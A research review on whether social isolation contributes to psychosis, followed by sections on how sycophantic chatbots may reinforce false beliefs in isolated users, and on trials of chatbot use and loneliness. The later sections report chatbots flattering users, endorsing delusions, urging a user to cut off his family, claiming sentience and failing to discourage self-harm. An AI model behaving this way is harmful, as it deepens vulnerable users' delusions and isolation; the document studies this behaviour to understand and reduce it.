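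Stilo, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Further evidence of a cumulative effect of social disadvantage*, asked 332 patients and 301 other residents of south London about earlier periods of their lives too. They counted six disadvantages: living alone, being single, unemployment, renting, overcrowding and poverty. The table gives the odds ratios for having at least two of these disadvantages, adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity.

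| Time | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Five years before onset | 2.14 (1.35 to 3.39) |
| One year before onset | 3.35 (2.13 to 5.27) |
| At onset | 7.09 (4.04 to 12.43) |
| First contact with services | 8.05 (4.61 to 14.06) |

The odds ratio nearly quadruples as onset approaches, so a study that interviews patients only at first contact will greatly exaggerate how disadvantaged they were beforehand. The increase may be partly a cause of psychosis and partly an effect, since losing a job or a partner could help to bring it on and early symptoms could lead to either loss. But patients were already worse off five years before onset. Disadvantage was also a poor predictor of who would fall ill, because 60% of the comparison group had at least two of the six indicators when interviewed.

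### Direct measures of isolation

Living alone and being single are only crude indicators of isolation. For *Unemployment, social isolation, achievement–expectation mismatch and psychosis*, Reininghaus, Morgan and colleagues (2008) measured contact directly by asking 546 ÆSOP participants how much time they spent with family, friends and other people in a typical week. The odds of psychosis were 2.79 times as high (confidence interval 1.60 to 4.87) in people with low contact, roughly the bottom quarter, as in people with high contact, after adjustment for employment, age, sex, ethnicity and study site. The odds ratio was higher for low contact with friends (2.65) than for low contact with family (1.72), though the confidence intervals overlapped. The association was stronger for non-affective psychosis (odds ratio 3.84) and not statistically significant for psychosis in mania or depression.

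Reininghaus and colleagues also tested whether isolation changed the effect of unemployment. Unemployment multiplied the odds of non-affective psychosis by 7.52 (2.97 to 19.08) among people with low social contact, but by only 1.36 (0.47 to 3.93) among people with high contact. This would suggest that friends and relatives protect people from the worst effects of losing work, but the test for interaction gave a p-value of 0.051, just short of the usual threshold, and only 138 participants had non-affective psychosis. The test was also on the ratio scale, so it does not directly measure the number of extra cases.

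Isolation also seemed to delay treatment. Reininghaus and colleagues found that unemployed patients went longer without treatment than those who worked or studied, but only if they had low or medium social contact. Someone with a job or close friends is more likely to meet a person who notices that something is wrong.

This study's weakness is that its researchers asked about a typical week after the participants had fallen ill. A safer design measures isolation before anyone falls ill. Malmberg and colleagues (1998) used the records of about 50,000 young Swedish men who had answered questions about their social lives when conscripted. Men who had fewer than two close friends or preferred small groups were more likely to be admitted to hospital with schizophrenia over the next 15 years.

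More recent evidence comes from UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers who were mostly aged 40 to 69 when they joined. *Social isolation and risk of schizophrenia* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) followed participants for an average of 12.3 years and identified 315 cases from hospital and death records. Those who were isolated at the start had 1.73 times the risk of the others (1.37 to 2.18), after adjustment for demographic, socioeconomic and lifestyle factors. This ratio is smaller than in most of the case-control studies, as we would expect if interviewing patients after onset had inflated the earlier results. But it may not apply to young adults, because recruiting people in middle age excludes most of those who develop psychosis early. In the EU-GEI study, 68% of men and 51% of women with psychosis had come to services before they were 35.

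### Loneliness

Research on loneliness is more plentiful, but most of it is weaker. Michalska da Rocha and colleagues (2018) pooled 13 studies with 15,647 participants and found a correlation of 0.32 between loneliness and psychotic symptoms (0.20 to 0.44). This correlation is moderate, with loneliness statistically accounting for about a tenth of the variation in symptoms. Results varied widely between studies, most of which measured loneliness and symptoms at the same time.

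People diagnosed with psychosis are often lonely. *A randomised feasibility trial comparing group and individual format GROUPS FOR HEALTH* cites estimates that about 80% of people with psychosis are lonely, compared with 35% of the general population. In one of the studies it cites, only 30% of patients had more than one social contact in the previous week. But psychotic illness can itself cause loneliness in many ways, including through stigma and time in hospital. Loneliness also seems less specific to psychosis than isolation does. *To what extent does severity of loneliness vary* describes research in which people with psychosis were more isolated but less lonely than people with mood disorders.

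A few experiments have tried to change loneliness directly. Lamster and colleagues (2017) gave healthy volunteers false feedback about how lonely they were compared with other people, and found that paranoid thoughts decreased when loneliness did. Random assignment makes reverse causation an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment was small and brief, and passing paranoid thoughts in healthy volunteers are very different from delusions.

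Few researchers have measured both loneliness and isolation in the same people, as *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* points out about health research generally. This makes it hard to know whether lonely people develop symptoms because they feel lonely or because they see few people.

### Genetic evidence on direction

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants to study cause and effect. People inherit their variants largely at random, long before they could develop schizophrenia, so the illness cannot have changed those variants. If variants that make people slightly lonelier also raise the risk of schizophrenia, and do so only by making people lonely, then loneliness is one of its causes. Researchers can also run the analysis the other way, using variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia, to test whether susceptibility to the illness makes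 people lonely.

Andreu-Bernabeu, Díaz-Caneja and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic contribution to the relationship of loneliness and social isolation with schizophrenia*, applied this method to genetic data from UK Biobank. They used a combined trait that other researchers had built from loneliness, social contact and having someone to confide in, and found evidence that it and schizophrenia affect each other. They concluded that the trait's effect on schizophrenia was the larger one. That comparison is shaky because one estimate is a change in the odds of schizophrenia and the other is a change in a score for loneliness and isolation.

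On the separate questions, Andreu-Bernabeu and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with loneliness raised the risk of schizophrenia, and variants associated with being able to confide in someone lowered it. They found no evidence of causation in either direction for the frequency of visits from family and friends. Smaller households seemed to be a result of susceptibility to schizophrenia rather than a cause of it. So the evidence for a causal effect on schizophrenia was strongest for the subjective side of social life and weakest for visits and household size, the two measures closest to a count of contacts. Wu and colleagues did find a protective effect for one kind of contact, with an odds ratio of 0.49 (0.31 to 0.77) for variants associated with taking part in group activities.

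None of these estimates is robust. Andreu-Bernabeu and colleagues had only 12 to 19 variants for each social trait, and the estimates were inconsistent across variants. One of their methods even reversed the direction of the effect, though its error was so large that the reversal means little. More seriously, a variant may affect schizophrenia by a route that bypasses the social trait. If it makes people suspicious, they may become lonely and, separately, more prone to delusions, and the analysis could wrongly attribute the delusions to loneliness. Newer work at least avoids mixing feelings with contact. *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* bases its genetic measure on household size, visits and a lack of leisure activities, and excludes loneliness.

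### Social defeat and social deafferentation

Two hypotheses about how social conditions could affect the brain differ on whether the harm comes from being excluded or from being alone.

Jean-Paul Selten and Elizabeth Cantor-Graae proposed the social defeat hypothesis in 2005. They argued that long experience as an outsider or a subordinate makes the brain's dopamine system overreact, so that trivial events start to feel deeply significant. They drew partly on experiments in which researchers put a male rat into the cage of a larger one, which attacks it. The defeated rat's dopamine system becomes more reactive, and the effects are worse if it then lives alone. Dopamine is a plausible link between defeat and psychosis because nearly all antipsychotic drugs act on it.

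Social defeat explains the migration findings well. It predicts high risk in groups that the majority looks down on, including children born in the new country, who have lost no friends by migrating. Selten and colleagues suggest that Israel's overall ratio is low because its migrants went from being excluded to being included. Ethiopian migrants there still had about three times the risk of the comparison population, which is consistent with this explanation if they remained more excluded than other migrants.

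Ralph Hoffman, an American psychiatrist, proposed the social deafferentation hypothesis in 2007. Deafferentation is the loss of incoming nerve signals. After an amputation, people often feel the missing limb, and some people who lose their sight begin to see faces and figures, apparently because the brain produces perceptions of its own when it receives too little input. Hoffman suggested that when a vulnerable person withdraws from others, the parts of the brain that interpret other people similarly receive too little input and start to generate voices and hidden agents. This would explain why hallucinated voices so often seem to belong to someone and why delusions usually involve other people's intentions.

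The hypotheses make different predictions about someone who sees almost nobody and is content. Deafferentation implies a raised risk, since the brain still receives little social input, whereas social defeat does not. Only social defeat predicts clear danger for someone who has plenty of company but is bullied every day. The genetic results on loneliness and confiding fit social defeat somewhat better, because visits appeared to have no effect. The study by Reininghaus and colleagues, in which time spent with others predicted psychosis, is easier to reconcile with deafferentation. Neither finding is decisive, because people who feel rejected tend to see fewer people. The ethnic density effect fits both hypotheses, since a larger community offers acceptance as well as company. A trial that gave people with early symptoms more company could help to separate the hypotheses. Almost any ordinary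 contact should help if deafferentation is right, but if social defeat is right, the contact would have to make people feel accepted.

### Early withdrawal, shared genes and diagnostic bias

The most obvious alternative explanation is that isolation is an early symptom. In research by Heinz Häfner and colleagues in Germany, the early phase of schizophrenia lasted about five years on average before the first psychotic symptoms, and often included social withdrawal. The difference that Stilo and colleagues found five years before onset could therefore still reflect illness. Other findings are harder to explain this way. Stilo and colleagues describe a Danish study of 5,341 people with schizophrenia, in which those who were single or not fully employed were at greater risk of admission up to 15 years later. Morgan and colleagues' results held among patients whose early phase and untreated illness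 had both been short, which gave them less time to lose friends because of the illness.

Even a gap of 15 years does not rule out a difference in temperament. In a British study of people born in 1946, children who later developed schizophrenia were more likely to prefer playing alone at ages four and six. Stilo and colleagues tried to adjust for how well patients had got on socially before they became ill, but so many data were missing that the odds ratio at first contact rose from 9.5 to 26. Their study therefore can't show whether lifelong temperament explains the association.

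On Hoffman's account, withdrawal could be both a symptom and a cause of psychosis. A teenager who stops seeing friends because of vague early suspicions would lose the contact that might have kept those suspicions in check. If so, studies that exclude the years just before onset to avoid reverse causation could miss the period when isolation does the most damage. Statistical adjustment for early symptoms could also hide some of isolation's effect.

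Shared genes could produce some of the association by making people both solitary and prone to psychosis. The genetic overlap measured so far is small. Andreu-Bernabeu and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of 0.17 between schizophrenia and a combined trait of loneliness and isolation, on a scale where 1 would mean complete overlap. In a Spanish sample, a genetic score for that trait explained only 0.56% of the variation in who had schizophrenia. But such scores capture only a fraction of inherited influences, so these figures cannot reliably rule out a larger role for genes.

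Comparing siblings is a better way to deal with family influences, because they share a home and about half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Sariaslan and colleagues (2015) did this for city living and neighbourhood deprivation in a study of 2.4 million Swedes, and the associations with schizophrenia disappeared. The result seriously challenges the idea that deprived urban neighbourhoods cause schizophrenia, and it shows how misleading a strong association can be. A similar comparison between isolated and sociable siblings would be much more persuasive than another adjusted odds ratio.

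Some researchers think that the high rates among minorities result partly from misdiagnosis, as when a doctor mistakes a reasonable fear of racism for paranoia, or a religious experience for a delusion. Selten and colleagues consider this unlikely. Most studies of symptoms and long-term outcomes have not found a major bias, and risk is also high among Eastern Europeans in Western Europe, whose culture is not very different. *Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders in Caribbean-born migrants and their descendants* (Tortelli, Errazuriz and colleagues, 2015) notes that researchers have reported high rates in England since the 1960s. That doesn't rule out misdiagnosis, because bias could have lasted as long. The ethnic density effect is better evidence against it, since bias would have to be stronger in wards with fewer minority residents to produce that effect.

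Misdiagnosis probably inflates some of the ratios for minorities, but it can't explain why isolated people have more psychosis within a single ethnic group, as they did among the White British participants in the study by Morgan and colleagues. The case for isolation as a cause of psychosis therefore does not depend on the migration research.

The evidence makes it plausible that isolation contributes modestly to psychosis, but does not prove it. Isolation often precedes diagnosis by years, and the association remains after adjusting for poverty or employment. The ratio of 1.73 from UK Biobank is a more reasonable guide to the size of the association than the much higher figures from interviews with patients, although early illness and temperament could account for some or all of it. If the association were entirely causal, and 20 in every 100,000 people with ordinary amounts of contact developed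 psychosis each year, about 35 in every 100,000 isolated people would. Loneliness, exclusion or having nobody to confide in may matter more than the amount of contact, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the migration research and a few fragile genetic estimates. None of these studies examined chatbots, so they are a reason to test whether isolated users come to more harm, not evidence that they do.

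## How constant agreement could strengthen a false belief when nobody else objects

One proposed reason isolated users might come to more harm is a feedback loop. A chatbot agrees with an odd idea, the user becomes surer of it and returns for more agreement, and nobody else hears about it in time to object. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they say much of their account is speculative.

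### The steps of the loop

Suppose a man who lives alone sees the same grey van outside his flat three days in a row and wonders whether someone is watching him. He mentions it to a chatbot he normally uses for recipes. This would be a typical start, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that most cases of AI-associated psychosis begin with harmless everyday use and develop gradually.

A chatbot tells a man who is suspicious of a van that he is right to trust his instincts, and offers to help him record when the van comes and goes. Dohnány and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation a speaker's confidence helps listeners judge how far to believe a claim, but chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. The man takes the reply as the view of a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more convinced. His record of the van's movements soon gives him more to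 be suspicious about. The same reply may have a larger effect on people with psychosis, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbots because they are always available and talking to one carries no risk of rejection. Some users withdraw from other people altogether. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

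A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, often with notes saved from earlier conversations, so its own remarks about the van help shape what it writes next. Users can also carry context over by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations.

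Isolation enters the loop when the man has nobody to tell. A neighbour might know that the van belongs to a plumber working at number 12, and an old friend might remember that he gets suspicious when he sleeps badly. The chatbot has no way of knowing either. Losing the people who would have objected could make the same amount of use more harmful, so isolation would be a moderator here and not just a reason for use. (The social deafferentation hypothesis offers a separate route from isolation to delusions, one that doesn't depend on anybody objecting.)

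On this account, contact with other people helps only if someone who would object hears about the belief. A man who has a dozen friends but tells none of them his suspicions about the van is in much the same position as a recluse, and a friend who agrees with him could make matters worse. Neither case would be identified by measuring the size of his social network.

### Folie à deux

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described folie à deux, or "madness of two", in 1877. In this rare condition, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a close companion who was previously well. They believed it arose only when the two had lived closely together for a long time, cut off from outside influences, and when the delusion was fairly plausible. They recommended separating the pair.

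Later case reports support the link with isolation, though not strongly. In 1995, Silveira and Seeman reviewed 61 published cases and found that about two-thirds of the pairs were socially isolated. But the review had no comparison group of isolated pairs who did not share a delusion. Doctors who had learned that isolation was a condition of the disorder were also more likely to look for it.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that comparing chatbots to folie à deux is more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. It also notes that the latest diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, no longer list folie à deux as a separate diagnosis. Dohnány and colleagues say only that the loop resembles folie à deux in extreme cases, and they make no strong claims about whether chatbots have beliefs.

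It is also unclear whether the user or the chatbot is the inducer. The user usually has the idea first, which would make the user the inducer and the chatbot the companion. This could matter for treatment, because separation traditionally helped the companion more than the inducer. Taking away the chatbot might stop the user's belief from growing without getting rid of it.

### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much two friends could matter. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of a belief are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the man starts with odds of 1 to 20 that someone is watching him. The chatbot agrees ten times, and each time he wrongly treats its agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Then two friends object, and each objection has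 a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

| Stage | Odds that he is being watched | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before he mentions it | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| After ten agreements | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| After the first friend objects | 0.72 to 1 | 42% |
| After the second friend objects | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |

The man wrongly treats each agreement as new and informative. A ratio of 1.5 would be correct if, for example, the chatbot agreed with 90% of true suspicions and 60% of false ones. If it agrees with everyone, the ratio is 1, and ten agreements should not change his confidence at all. Even if the first agreement were informative, the other nine would add little evidence.

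The friends' influence would not last if they objected only once. Each objection cancels about three and a half agreements, so seven more agreements would bring him back to slightly above 74%. Someone who chats every night could receive that many in a week.

Whether isolation moderates the chatbot's effect in this example depends on whether the effect is measured in odds or in percentage points. Ten agreements multiply the man's odds for the belief by about 58 whether or not his friends object, so isolation does not moderate the effect on the odds. In percentage points, the agreements raise his belief by 69 points if he is isolated (from 4.8% to 74%), but by only 15 points if his friends' objections are counted from the start (from 0.3% to 15%). If a friend also persuaded him that the chatbot agrees with everybody, he would give its later replies less weight, and isolation would moderate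 the effect on both measures.

### Formal models

Chandra and colleagues built a more general model of the same process. In it, a user is unsure about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot considers two relevant facts and mentions one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, even if it has to make it up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial.

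In Chandra and colleagues' main simulations, each supporting fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as an agreement in the worked example. The user starts at even odds, so she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. They call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but about half of the simulated users spiralled when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic.

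They then tested two remedies. Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the rate of spiralling, but not to the level seen with an impartial chatbot, because a chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, especially against extreme flattery. Moderate flattery was harder to detect, so warned users still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued.

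In the model, unlike in the worked example, users voice opinions in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who started at odds of 1 to 20 would voice the odd idea in only about one round in 21. In the other rounds, a sycophantic chatbot would support the sensible view. Sycophancy reinforces whatever the user says, so it is most dangerous for someone who keeps returning to an idea they don't yet believe, as anxious people often do.

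The model includes only a user and a chatbot, so it cannot be used to test the effect of isolation directly. A friend who reported facts impartially would give the user evidence that the chatbot could not filter, which would presumably make spirals rarer.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played a chatbot. The user always began by asking whether coworkers had left them out of a lunch on purpose. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. This is weak evidence about people because no people took part and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

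### Experiments on agreement and confidence

Researchers have tested the early steps of the loop on human volunteers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

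*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' opinions more extreme and made them more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants still preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it less biased.

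A quarrel or a political question rarely has a single right answer, so becoming more confident about one isn't necessarily a mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) avoids this problem by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule. Feedback that confirmed their guesses made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the answer. This is good evidence that agreement can raise confidence in a false belief. However, people have little personal stake in a puzzle, and none of these experiments produced anything like a delusion.

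The evidence that users then tell other people less is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and then to imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort.

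In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7. They spent no less time with other people, but they could still have confided in them less, which is what matters for the loop. The effects were not significantly larger among people with weaker social networks, which counts against the idea that isolation makes sycophancy more harmful. However, few of these paid online volunteers were probably severely isolated, and the study did not measure delusions.

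### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines severe cases, using 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them recruited through a support group. Where the model was known, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used another AI model to label the messages, and its labels matched the majority human judgement in 78% of a checked sample.

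More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When users raised evidence against a belief, the chatbots sometimes explained it away. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept users talking, but users who were already deeply attached may have been more likely both to write such messages and to keep talking.

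Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people to estimate how the user and the chatbot influenced each other. They used earlier delusional messages to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion. A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the data significantly better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and took nearly twice as long to halve.

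The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence overall, shaping its later ones with an effect that took about two and a half turns to halve. This supports the step in which the chat history carries an idea forward. It also suggests that reducing flattery may not be enough, because a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages could keep repeating a mistake it made 20 messages ago.

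However, timing is only indirect evidence of cause. After a sleepless night, a user might write increasingly delusional messages for hours regardless of what the chatbot said, and its replies could still appear to predict the next message. All the participants had experienced delusions, and the study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. The logs also lack most of the relevant information about isolation. The researchers labelled messages in which users said they felt alone, but did not measure how many people each user saw or whether a friend had objected.

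### Tests of newer models

Researchers have also tested how chatbots reply to delusional messages. In JAMA Psychiatry in 2026, Shen and colleagues reported that ChatGPT replied less appropriately to single psychotic prompts than to ordinary ones. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in simulated conversations, and many of them confirmed the user's delusions. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single prompts can miss a gradual decline, because each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone losing touch with reality. Its scripted user becomes steadily more ill and develops delusions about the AI.

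The most realistic test so far, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 extracts from the real chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Newer models replied at each point where the original chatbot had replied, and the researchers counted how often the replies showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

Behaviours in the delusional category appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but only 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers chose the worst parts of the original conversations. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same extracts, its rate was 50.3%, a fairer baseline. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4.20 had rates of 64.1% and about 70%. Anthropic's large Claude Opus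 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models behaved worse with longer conversation histories. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is worrying for heavy users, whose conversations can run to thousands of messages. The test left out the memory features that many chatbots now have. It also used fixed extracts, so it could not show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next. Models released since then may behave differently.

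### Objections to the loop

Carlbring and Andersson's objection that delusions have always incorporated new technology applies to the loop too. A 1919 psychoanalytic paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires. On their view, the chatbot merely gave the man with the van someone to tell. Mehta and colleagues' results count against this, but not decisively. A trial that deliberately encouraged delusions would be unethical, but a company could ethically assign some users at random to a version that agrees less and check whether they express fewer delusional ideas.

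Chatbots can also contradict their users. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theories using specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that adjusting a chatbot's replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation, although its users were simulated. If a chatbot behaved like this, isolation could have the opposite effect to the one clinicians fear. An isolated man, unlike a well-connected one, would not hear about the plumber from his neighbour, so the chatbot might be the only one to suggest an innocent explanation.

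People can avoid a chatbot that disagrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three versions of a chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Dohnány and colleagues point out that dissatisfied users can give a chatbot new instructions or start a fresh conversation. Disagreement from a family member is harder to avoid.

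Objections may not work at all. Delusions by definition resist contrary evidence, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting one is often ineffective. The likelihood ratio of 1/4 in the worked example would therefore be far too optimistic for someone who is already ill. Friends can probably help most in the first days or weeks, while the man still half doubts his suspicion.

No study has yet shown the whole loop in isolated people. The evidence that agreement raises confidence comes from online volunteers with ordinary beliefs, and the evidence that chat history sustains delusions comes from a small group of people who were already deluded. The evidence is weakest for the link involving isolation, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that users felt less need to talk to others but not that they saw less of them. Researchers could test this link more directly by asking chatbot users whether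 they had told anyone else about an unusual idea, then following them to see whether those who had told nobody became more convinced.

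## What experiments show about chatbot use and loneliness

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. In randomised trials lasting two to four weeks, researchers have found no lasting benefit, but also no clear sign that modest use makes people lonelier.

Most of the evidence comes from five teams. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness immediately before and after conversations, in single sessions and then daily for a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial comparing a chatbot with a fellow student. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and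 OpenAI, compared several versions of one chatbot. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Chatbot use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 online workers | Talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing | 15 minutes | One session |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 676 adults who finished | Answering the loneliness questions only | 15 minutes a day | 7 days |
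| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Word games | At least 10 minutes a day | 21 days |
| Li | 296 first-semester students | Texting a random student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | 8 to 10 messages a day | 14 days |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Other versions of the same chatbot | 5.3 minutes a day on average | 28 days |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | 2,028 UK adults | Colder or warmer versions of the same chatbot | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday | 4 weeks |
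| Kirk and colleagues, single use | 1,506 UK adults | Colder or warmer versions of the same chatbot | One conversation | Follow-up after a month |

### Relief after a conversation

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Some participants talked to Jessie knowing it was a chatbot, and others talked to it after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, before and after their 15-minute session.

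| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after people talked to either the chatbot or another person. It fell less after they watched YouTube, and that change was not statistically significant. But the groups were too small to show that a chatbot is as good as a person, and the other person was a stranger recruited from the same website. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier, so almost any activity would seem helpful by comparison.

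The trial also excluded many of its participants. Of the 601 people recruited, 305 failed a comprehension question, and most of those excluded later had realised that the supposed person was a chatbot. The results were similar when De Freitas and colleagues included those who had failed the question. The results for the group meant to believe that Jessie was human are harder to interpret, because only 37% of its members believed it, and they may have differed from the other participants.

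In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. The version told to act as a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. A formal assistant that offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1 points, and a version limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion produced no significant reduction. The companion's advantage came mainly from making people feel heard and less from how competently it conversed.

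The experiment may understate how much comfort general-purpose assistants give, because its assistant was instructed to be impersonal and commercial ones are often friendly. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, which includes joking, showing emotion and taking a personal interest in the user. The average rating rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Confiding in ChatGPT is probably more like talking to the experiment's companion version than to its impersonal assistant.

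Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they answered the same questions about loneliness twice in 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only after the chat, and the chatbot still appeared to reduce it. This makes it less likely that such guesses explain the result, but participants who have just spent 15 minutes with a "companion" may still suspect why a researcher is asking about loneliness.

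### Whether the relief lasts until the next day

For the week-long trial, De Freitas and colleagues moved the chatbot Jessie to GPT-4 and gave it a memory of earlier conversations. Averaged over the seven days, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The drop was largest on the first day but occurred every day.

Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it declined about as quickly in the control group, whose members only answered the questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People who join a study on a bad day also tend to feel better later, whatever the researchers do. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed the whole decline to the chatbot.

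If the benefit lasted, chatbot users should have been less lonely than the control group before each session, nearly a day after their previous conversation. Their loneliness scores before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The chatbot users therefore do not seem to have started their sessions any less lonely than people without a chatbot. This suggests that most of the relief had gone by the next day, though the comparison is approximate, partly because 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group.

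De Freitas and colleagues have come to describe this result more precisely. Their 2024 working paper concluded that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the version published in the Journal of Consumer Research (2026), refers to momentary reductions after use. The researchers also limit their claim to momentary feelings, over a day and a week, in a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

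### Trials with a comparison group over two or three weeks

Guingrich and Graziano followed people for three weeks and used measures less sensitive to passing moods. Their loneliness questionnaire, the full UCLA scale, includes statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". They also measured social health, which includes whether people feel they belong in their community. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with playing word games.

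The trial had too few people to rule out a small benefit or harm, even if adjusting for initial scores made it more sensitive. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is twice the momentary relief in the week-long trial.

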